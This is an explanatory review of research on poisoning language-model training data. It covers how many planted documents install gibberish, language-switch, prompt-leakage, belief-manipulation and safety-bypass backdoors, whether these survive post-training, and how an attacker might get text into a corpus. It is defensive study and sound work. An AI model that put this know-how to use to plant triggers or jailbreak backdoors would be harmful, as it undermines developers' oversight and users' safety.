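# Does data poisoning scale from gibberish to insecure code and safety bypass?

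## What the question is and how poisoning is measured

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to it because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish there.

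Most of the attacks that researchers study try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text, and the attacker chooses the target behaviour. A denial-of-service backdoor makes the model produce useless output such as gibberish. A safety bypass, which papers often call a "jailbreak backdoor", makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Other backdoors make a coding assistant write insecure code, or make an agent (a model that can use tools and run commands) carry out an attacker's instruction.

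### From a planted page to a deployed model

Suppose a prankster wants chatbots to answer in rhyme whenever someone mentions Little Ambrick, a village that does not exist. She publishes a few hundred web pages about gardening and bus routes in which the text turns to verse after the village's name. Some months later, a developer's crawler copies her pages along with billions of others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, describes a quicker method. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

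The pages now enter pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). For the openly documented model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Each time the model trains on one of the prankster's pages, it becomes a little more likely to produce verse after the village's name. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

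Post-training turns the model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the examples are pairs of answers, one marked as better, and training shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The prankster's model is trained on thousands of questions with sensible prose answers, then on pairs in which the clearer answer is marked as better, then on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. None of this material mentions Little Ambrick. The model picks up a general habit of writing prose, but only testing can show whether that habit also replaces the verse after the village's name. If it doesn't, the model will still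 respond in couplets when a user asks for the bus times to Little Ambrick, but will behave like a normal chatbot for everybody else.

Developers run the stages in different orders. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop it. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, started with RL and finished with SFT. An attacker who plants poisoned web pages usually cannot know how the model will be trained afterwards.

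Attackers can also target the later stages of training directly. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, and preference data from large numbers of paid raters, any of whom could be hostile. Developers check this data far more closely than web text, so it is harder to poison, but if poison does get in, less training follows that could undo its effect.

### The question Anthropic left open

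Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could make models of every size they tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The study was a joint project of the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. In its October 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it did not know whether more complicated behaviours, such as writing backdoored code or getting around safety guardrails, would follow the same pattern. It added that previous work had already found both more difficult than denial-of-service attacks, such as making a model produce gibberish.

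For safety bypass, that previous work includes *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which put several behaviours through the same training and found that gibberish survived but safety bypass did not. "More difficult" can mean that a behaviour needs more poison to appear or that it is less likely to survive later training. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of poison and watched when gibberish appeared during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planted the same share of poison for each behaviour and measured what was left after SFT and DPO. A behaviour that needs very few documents could still disappear in later training, while one that needs many could persist. Souly and colleagues list the two questions as separate gaps in their own work. They had not assessed whether backdoors last through realistic post-training, and they did not know whether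 data requirements grow with the complexity of the behaviour.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

The amount of poison can itself mean two things. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data. The poisoning rate is poisoned material as a share of all training data. If an attacker plants N documents of average length L in a corpus of D tokens, the rate is

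$$r = \frac{N \times L}{D}$$

so for a fixed N the rate falls as the corpus grows, and for a fixed r the number of documents has to grow with it.

The difference is large because bigger models train on more text. A common rule of thumb, which Souly and colleagues followed, is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs 12 million poisoned tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. A fixed set of 250 documents is about 420,000 tokens in both cases, since the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. The table also includes the same calculation for a recent model, using the 22-trillion-token corpus from *K2-Horizon*.

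| Training corpus | Tokens at a rate of 0.1% | The same in documents of 1,680 tokens | Rate if the attacker plants 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 22 trillion tokens | 22 billion | about 13 million | 0.0000019% |

The last row is only a calculation, because Souly and colleagues' experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens. Anthropic said nobody knew how far the trend would hold.

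If success depends on the rate, models become safer as they grow because the attacker has to write more pages. If it depends on the count, growth doesn't protect them, and the larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant the same few hundred pages. Gibberish attacks followed the count, so it matters a great deal whether insecure code and safety bypass do too.

Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned documents fully describes how feasible an attack is. Zhang and colleagues argued that a rate of 0.1% is within reach, even though it would seem to require an absurd amount of writing. They cited an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a scheduled copy of the site, and calculated that this alone could poison up to 0.27% of one well-known training corpus. A document count leaves out length. Anthropic remarked that anyone who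 could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make the page longer, and that the real bottleneck is getting material into the dataset at all.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, although the usual expectation is that it weakens the backdoor or at worst does nothing. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tests, each with an instruction that invited the cheating and served as the trigger. Trained only on those examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When such examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the figure rose to 16% with the instruction present. Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model can attribute the behaviour to the task as a whole, but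 from clean examples without the trigger it can learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The results mean that a lower poisoning rate does not guarantee a weaker attack, but the experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so I would not infer much from them about web-scale pretraining.

### What "harder" can mean

Comparing gibberish with insecure code therefore requires at least three separate measurements: how many poisoned examples are needed before the backdoor starts to work during training (installation), whether it still works after further training on clean data (persistence), and how often the target behaviour appears when the trigger is present (reliability).

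These measures can rank two behaviours differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prankster's rhyming backdoor takes 200 pages to install and fires on 98 of every 100 mentions of Little Ambrick at the end of pretraining. SFT on prose answers then cuts that to 4. A rival wants the model to recommend the village's non-existent clock museum. He needs 5,000 pages, and the recommendation appears in only 30 of 100 answers, but no post-training example counters it and the rate is still 30 when the chatbot is released. Rhyme is the easier behaviour by poison count and by reliability at the end of pretraining. The museum recommendation is far easier by persistence, and it is the only one of the two that a user is at all likely to see.

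Experiments cannot always take these measurements cleanly. Gibberish is easy to spot at any point in pretraining, because a healthy model never produces it. A safety bypass cannot be measured until post-training is over. Souly and colleagues explain that a model without safety training will continue a harmful prompt with harmful text anyway, so there is no refusal to bypass. If the trigger does nothing after post-training, the model may never have learned the backdoor, or it may have learned it and then lost it. Insecure code presents a milder version of this problem, because researchers can measure it reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

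Whether an attack counts as persistent also depends on the threshold used. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with an unpoisoned model. That is a reasonable test of whether any effect survived, but a backdoor could pass it even if its success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

### Scoring a backdoor

The basic score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Reliability is the ASR. Persistence describes how the ASR changes under further training, and the poison count for installation is the number of poisoned examples needed to raise the ASR to a chosen level.

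A high ASR is not enough for an attacker. A chatbot that rhymes in every answer has a perfect ASR for Little Ambrick, but its developer would quickly notice the rhyming. Souly and colleagues therefore add two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model does not show the target behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the corresponding share for inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, such as a question about Little Ambrook. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants each of them to be high.

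High clean accuracy keeps the backdoor hidden in ordinary tests and ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, or users will set it off and grow suspicious. Near-trigger accuracy measures how reliably the model ignores phrases that resemble the trigger. If many similar phrases work, people will find the effect by accident, and a defender who is guessing at triggers needs only to come close. Souly and colleagues achieved a nearly complete success when they fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning that roughly one lookalike phrase in fourteen also worked.

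Published ASR figures are not always comparable, because researchers allow different numbers of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which follows planted text through clean SFT, DPO and RL into a working agent, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. The paper argues that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which seems right for that kind of harm. But this measure gives much higher figures. If a backdoor fires on 5% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its ASR is 5% with one attempt per prompt and 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, with 32.

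## Making models output gibberish with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment from scratch, which few poisoning studies can afford. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of randomly chosen tokens.

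Training models of four sizes with three amounts of poison gave 12 configurations. In these, larger models also trained on more clean data. If 250 documents work at every size, the extra clean data might be diluting the poison while the larger model learns more from each example, so that the two effects cancel out. To separate them, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, again with three amounts of poison, which added 12 configurations. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

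### How perplexity measures gibberish

The researchers scored the models by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a stretch of text is, token by token. If a text has T tokens and the t-th has probability p_t given everything before it, the standard definition is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Fluent English has low perplexity because most words follow fairly predictably from the ones before, while random tokens have very high perplexity.

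At regular intervals during training, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts to continue, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. The score is the difference in average perplexity between the two sets of continuations. According to the charts in Anthropic's announcement, perplexity without the trigger stayed below about 30 for the 7B and 13B models and between about 25 and 50 for the 600M model.

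Souly and colleagues count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text is noticeably degraded. They chose that threshold by looking at outputs, but its exact value matters little, because the successful runs finished more than 200 above the baseline and the runs with 100 documents never showed a large increase.

Because this score is an average, it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. An average increase of 200 could mean that the trigger ruins every continuation, or that it ruins some completely and leaves others intact. The main experiment is therefore good evidence that the poisoned documents install a backdoor, but weaker evidence that the backdoor works reliably.

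### 100 documents fail, 250 succeed

Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor robustly from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. For the 13B model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The table gives the rate for each size and shows when in training perplexity began to climb in Anthropic's chart for 250 documents. The poison was spread evenly through the training data, so a model halfway through training had seen about half of it.

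| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Share of training done when perplexity climbs | Poisoned documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 75% | about 190 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 45% | about 110 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 55–60% | about 140–150 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 55–60% | about 140–150 |

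The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from comparing two models. The attack failed on the 600M model trained on half the usual data, where 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0028% of the tokens. It worked on the 13B model with 250 documents, even though their share was about 17 times smaller.

The extra runs on the two smaller models are also evidence against the idea that two effects were cancelling out. When model size was fixed and the amount of clean data varied fourfold, perplexity rose sharply after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, so dilution seems to have very little effect over that range.

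The minimum number of documents of this kind probably lies between 100 and 250, but the study didn't test any values in between. In the longer runs, the climb usually began after 100 to 200 poisoned documents, so the models with only 100 may have stopped just short of it. With 500 documents, the climb began earlier, about a quarter of the way through training, and models of all four sizes ended with increases between about 355 and 460. The smallest model's output was much more garbled than with 250 documents, but the other three models' output was no more garbled.

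Anthropic describes attack success as "nearly identical" across model sizes. That fits the runs with 500 documents better than those with 250, where the smallest model was the last to succeed and finished at about 240, while the others finished at 400 or more. The difference is worrying because the smallest model was harder to poison than the larger ones. But the range of sizes was limited. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so Nolan (2025) was wrong to write in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that the result covered the largest models on the market. The experiments also never went above 40 tokens per parameter, and only the two smaller models reached that ratio.

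### Why the researchers chose gibberish

Gibberish has some practical use to an attacker, who could put the trigger on a website so that any poisoned model that retrieves the page becomes useless. But Souly and colleagues chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining.

They divide target behaviours by whether a raw pretrained model already shows them. Such a model does not normally output gibberish, but it does give harmful answers to harmful prompts until safety training teaches it to refuse.

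The researchers call safety bypass the ideal choice for their follow-up experiments, but studying it would have required too much training. Every run would have had to complete pretraining, instruction training and safety training before they could measure anything. For the gibberish curves, they could test unfinished models repeatedly. A comparable curve for safety bypass with only ten points would require post-training ten checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of each of the 72 models, or 720 rounds in total. This is a large part of why the question Anthropic left open is still hard to answer with experiments of the same kind.

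Insecure code falls somewhere in between. Souly and colleagues list it among the behaviours that are abnormal even during pretraining, so a researcher could in principle look for it in a raw model. But even an unpoisoned raw model writes some insecure code, because it learns from code written by people, some of which is insecure. The trigger would change how often flaws appear, which is much harder to detect than a page of gibberish.

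### Switching from English to German

Gibberish might also be unusually easy to learn, because any nonsense after the trigger will do. Souly and colleagues describe this as a collapse in the distribution of the model's text, and put most of the backdoors in earlier research in the same class. To test a behaviour in which the output stays coherent but changes in a specific way, they also trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. A language switch is easy to score objectively, and the score depends little on how capable the model is. Ratings of harmful answers can depend on capability, because a more capable model may write more useful answers.

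To save money, the researchers continued pretraining an existing open model, Pythia 6.9B, instead of training one from scratch. Its developers had published checkpoints along with the internal state needed to resume training exactly. The researchers started from the halfway checkpoint and trained on mixtures of clean and poisoned text, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. This time they measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered continuations that switched language.

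The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome. Models that had trained on the same number had similar ASRs, although those with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean text by then. In another test, the researchers took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on a short block of purely poisoned batches. (A batch is the group of examples used for one update to the model's parameters.) All three learned the switch after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

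When poisoned examples filled more of each batch, the model needed more of them to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of successive updates matters, though they did not test this hypothesis separately. A hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce a single update, whereas the same hundred spread over a hundred batches produce a hundred smaller updates, each to a model that the earlier ones have already changed. This effect would matter little to an attacker on the web, whose few hundred pages would rarely land in the same batch.

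The purely poisoned batches also made the model switch language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly corrected this. That fits the explanation Clarke and colleagues gave for their dilution result, although their evidence comes from fine-tuning and an image classifier. Poisoning early in pretraining is therefore more attractive to an attacker than poisoning at the end, because the clean text that follows makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident.

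None of this shows whether the German switch needs more poisoned examples than gibberish. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,100, or 16 times the 250 used for gibberish. But packing the poison together is the least efficient arrangement, and the researchers ran this test at the lowest learning rate of the original training, so each update changed the model only slightly. In the same paper's fine-tuning experiments, lower learning rates required more poisoned examples. The Pythia results do extend the finding that count matters more than rate to a second, less trivial behaviour, although switching languages is still very different from writing a subtle flaw into a program.

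### What later training removed

The 72 gibberish models were poisoned throughout pretraining and had no post-training, so none of them trained for long on clean data afterwards. The study's findings on persistence come from the language-switch experiments.

Clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly. The researchers trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its original 143,000-step schedule, then on clean text for the remaining steps, a little under 1,000. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, which means it falls about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. If the pattern held over hundreds of thousands of steps, a backdoor planted early might still partly work at the end of pretraining, but the experiment covered fewer than 1,000 clean steps.

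In longer tests from the halfway checkpoint, three different mixtures of poison all produced an ASR close to 100%, and the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Two backdoors with the same ASR right after poisoning can therefore differ in how long they last. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which features of the poison make a backdoor durable.

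Training aimed at the behaviour was much more effective. Since German stood in for harmful output, Souly and colleagues built a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. Real safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and this set does the equivalent for language. They tried it on two kinds of model:

- **GPT-3.5-turbo**, an older OpenAI model, had learned the switch in fine-tuning, from 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. About 100 alignment examples brought its ASR below 30%, though not to zero.
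- **Pythia 6.9B** had learned the switch in continued pretraining. The full set of 2,000 examples brought its ASR almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow instructions.

The GPT-3.5-turbo result may exaggerate how fragile backdoors are. The authors suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which would confine the backdoor to a small part of the model that later training could easily overwrite. The Pythia result is closer to what a web attacker would face, but it involves one fairly small model.

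How far either result applies to other behaviours depends on whether ordinary post-training trains against them. The alignment examples trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, even though none contained the trigger. Safety training does the same to a safety bypass, because it consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor inserts a particular flaw into code is less likely to have data that trains against it. On this reasoning, the German experiment is a fair model of safety bypass but probably overstates how well post-training would remove an insecure-code backdoor.

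The researchers write in their ethics statement that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they had no backdoor that persisted through realistic post-training. They also write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist.

Later papers have not always described this result accurately. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' study, together with the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues, as showing behaviours that survive SFT and DPO. Zhang and colleagues did show this, including for the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues reproduced, but Souly and colleagues did not. The error is surprising because Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando are authors of both papers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more accurate, treating the 250 documents as evidence that poisoning is plausible but not as proof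 that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model, adapting the search along the way. Anthropic also argues that the finding gives attackers limited help, since their main obstacle was already getting text into a training set, and they still have to design backdoors that survive post-training. Publishing the finding should therefore do more to alert defenders than to help attackers. The AI Security Institute also said it released the work to spur defensive action.

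At least one group drew the opposite lesson. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed subtly faulty code to AI companies' crawlers, and said the idea was largely based on this research. Futurism reported that members of the campaign work for major American AI companies. The campaign's existence doesn't mean its attack worked, but it does show that publication motivated people on both sides.

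Getting text into a training set is difficult, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), estimates the odds for one route, comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters of an open data pipeline. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would need to try roughly 190,000, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. That number may be too low, because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, and nobody has shown that 250 snippets of that length have the same effect as 250 documents of 1,680 tokens.

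Inspecting the data is hard when so little poison is enough. Hu and colleagues point out that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document. If 1,000 gibberish documents reach a developer's filter, it has to remove 90% of them to get down to the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If 10,000 arrive, it has to remove 99%.

Gibberish is also the easiest poison to filter. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims in another kind of attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison got in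 cannot filter it out, and they recommend examining the trained model as well.

That leaves the second of Anthropic's two inspections. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard benchmarks, so routine testing would not have exposed the poisoning. Anyone searching for a backdoor has to find it without knowing the trigger, and often without knowing the behaviour it causes. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's authors, told Nolan that a model that stops responding is fairly easy to detect, while one that has become less helpful to certain people is harder to detect.

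Moving second helps defenders only if they are equipped to take advantage of it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note concerned mainly with sophisticated attackers and insiders, argues that defenders have a strong advantage if they keep a tamper-proof record of all training data and audit the finished model. Forethought suspects that frontier companies currently do only the auditing, and adds that an attacker who can rehearse against those audits in advance may gain the advantage. A stranger planting web pages usually can't rehearse against a company's private tests, so Anthropic's judgement seems reasonable for the attack it studied. That judgement is much less certain for poison that reads like normal text and teaches a behaviour nobody is looking for.

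## Four behaviours put through the same training pipeline

The belief that safety bypass is harder to plant than gibberish comes largely from one experiment, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2024 and revised for a 2025 conference. Earlier researchers had mostly poisoned large language models during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead and put four behaviours through the same training, so their paper is a natural place to start a comparison, but later results change what one can conclude from it.

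### The pipeline and the four attacks

For each behaviour, the researchers trained a separate set of five models, with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They followed the recipe for an open model family that Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) published in *OLMo*. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo run. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and was scattered at random.

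The poisoned documents looked like conversations with a chatbot. An attacker on the web would not know which format the developer uses to mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so the researchers used the formats of five existing chatbots and avoided the one their own models would use.

The SFT data combined a collection of helpful conversations with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that includes many harmful requests. DPO then used the same two sources.

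Three of the four attacks were backdoors: gibberish, safety bypass and prompt leakage. In prompt leakage, the trigger makes the model repeat the text it has been given, which in a commercial product might include confidential instructions. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, pushes the model towards one side of a comparison, such as which of two printer brands is better or which of two rivers is longer. It has no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks.

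| Behaviour | Measure after post-training | Result with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of triggered replies with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Prompt leakage | Share of the prompt that the reply repeats, taking the best of up to ten replies | Beat a hand-written extraction prompt, except in the 604M model |
| Safety bypass | Share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judges unsafe | No measurable difference from clean models |
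| Belief manipulation | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer is the more probable one | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

The leakage score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the reply, divided by the length of the prompt. The tokens don't have to be side by side. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the reply repeats 40 of them in order, the score is 80%.

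These four scores use different scales. The gibberish score is an absolute success rate, but the researchers compared prompt leakage with a rival attack on clean models, because a clean model will also reveal its prompt if someone asks cleverly enough. The belief score compares the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it can rise without changing what the model would write. The paper's chart of these belief shifts ends at 25 percentage points. All three attacks persisted, which in the paper means they had a measurable effect, but only gibberish took over the model's replies almost completely.

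### Only gibberish has a minimum dose

Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest effective poisoning rate only for gibberish, their most potent attack. They trained models of all five sizes at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. Results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens, the backdoor was still clearly effective after SFT and DPO.

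Safety bypass failed at 100 million tokens, a hundred times the dose that was enough for gibberish. For these models and documents, then, it needs more than a hundred times as much poison as gibberish, if it can work at all. The paper doesn't show how much more, because the researchers never tried a higher dose. Perhaps 200 million tokens would have been enough, or these models might not have been able to learn it at any dose. They also never tried prompt leakage or belief manipulation at a lower dose, and either might work with as little poison as gibberish does.

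The gibberish threshold fits reasonably well with the later work of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. That is between the 100,000 tokens that had no clear effect in the earlier paper and the million that did. The fit is looser if one counts documents, because Zhang and colleagues' were short, probably a few hundred tokens each, so a million tokens would be a few thousand documents. Their backdoor also had to survive post-training, which the later study did not attempt. All of Zhang and colleagues' models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison and its share of the data always changed together, and it's unclear from the experiment which of the two mattered.

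### Why the safety bypass failed

The trigger did affect the poisoned safety-bypass models, often making their replies incoherent. In one published example, the 7B model began as if complying with a request for hate speech, then repeated a meaningless phrase over and over. A harmful-content classifier will usually label such a reply safe. If the researchers had scored coherence instead, they might well have reported a persistent backdoor that produces nonsense.

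The two versions of the paper explain the failure differently. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor". In the conference version, they deny that SFT and DPO removed it, and report that the models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before any safety training. They hypothesise that safety bypass may need a higher poisoning rate. The change matters for comparing behaviours because the later version implies that poisoning never reliably installed the backdoor in the first place. The paper therefore no longer supports the claim that safety training removes a safety bypass planted in pretraining.

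The evidence for the new explanation is fairly thin, because the researchers give only sample outputs from before post-training, with no success rates. The samples do support it. In them, the 7B model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and argued convincingly for the attacker's printer brand, but its triggered answer to a harmful request was already muddled.

One possible cause is that the models were too weak. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. They call their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones, but also suggest that limited pretraining may have left the models unable to follow a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe request. If both statements are true, the models are good approximations for gibberish but poor ones for safety bypass. Producing random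 characters requires no skill, while a harmful answer has to be relevant, readable and different for every request.

Post-training may also have contributed, since safety training works directly against a safety bypass. The safety training data was unusually close to what the attacker had planted, because the poisoned documents took their harmful requests from the same HH-RLHF dataset. Nothing in post-training worked against gibberish in the same way. The SFT examples were all readable, but the models already wrote readable text when the trigger was absent, so these examples gave them little to unlearn. Post-training could therefore damage a safety bypass and leave a gibberish backdoor alone, even if the models had learned both equally well.

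So "did not persist" could mean that safety bypass needs more poison, that it needs a better model, that safety training is unusually good at removing it, or that the classifier missed what the trigger did. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, but later work helps with some of them:

- **Model ability.** Souly and colleagues installed a safety bypass in an 8B chat model with about 100 fine-tuning examples. That model was hardly larger than Zhang and colleagues' biggest, but it had been through full training and could already write good answers. This is strong evidence that the behaviour is not intrinsically slow to learn. But no safety training followed the poison, so the result leaves persistence open.
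- **Size and length of training.** Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, also on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, and a harmful agent action survived SFT, DPO and RL. A small, briefly trained model can therefore keep a harmful backdoor. The agent had to reproduce a single fixed command, though, which is much easier than composing a coherent answer to an unfamiliar request.
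- **Opposition from later training.** Souly and colleagues' German experiment suggests that safety training would weaken even a well-installed safety bypass, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning mostly survived safety training.

None of these experiments planted a safety bypass in the pretraining data of a capable model and then put the model through ordinary safety training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which fits many pretraining experiments into a single run, repeats Zhang and colleagues' gibberish and prompt-leakage attacks, but it leaves out safety bypass and evaluates the model without safety tuning. Zhang and colleagues propose a more ambitious test, in which developers would deliberately include harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and see which ones still work at the end. This would avoid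 most of the problems with small models and add little to the cost of a run the developer had already planned.

### Why prompt leakage grew with model size

Prompt leakage was the only one of the four attacks that clearly worked better in larger models. The backdoor did worse than the hand-written extraction prompt in the 604-million-parameter model but better in the larger ones, where its lead grew as the attacker sampled more replies.

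Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This seems right, since the attack requires the model to keep track of a long passage and copy it accurately. A model that is bad at copying will leak little, however well it has learned what the trigger means.

The other three attacks had less room to show a pattern. Gibberish was already close to 100%, and safety bypass never rose above the level of the clean models. A shift in belief only requires the model to give one short answer a somewhat higher probability than another, which even a tiny model can learn. The researchers add that incomplete training may have hidden an effect of size. The benchmark scores fit this explanation, since the average rose only from 47% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest, which had twelve times as many parameters.

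The lack of a pattern here is therefore only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Hu and colleagues, who trained on the same number of tokens, found that success rose with size in every configuration they tried.

### Planted beliefs fade after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues repeated the belief attack in 2026 with models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three of the original product comparisons. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and measured the shift in preference before and after SFT. Because the corpus grew with the model, the table can pair models that saw nearly the same number of poisoned tokens at poisoning rates that differed tenfold, a comparison the original experiment did not allow. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes.

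| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before SFT | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | about 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | about 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before SFT, the size of the shift follows the amount of poison, not its share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for gibberish, but the behaviour here is subtler and has no trigger. With only three product comparisons, differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the pattern also roughly holds across the rest of the results.

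The two models in each pair are alike before SFT, but afterwards the larger one has lost much more of the planted preference. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%. The same data therefore supports opposite answers about scale, depending on whether one measures how strongly poisoning plants the preference or how much of it survives SFT.

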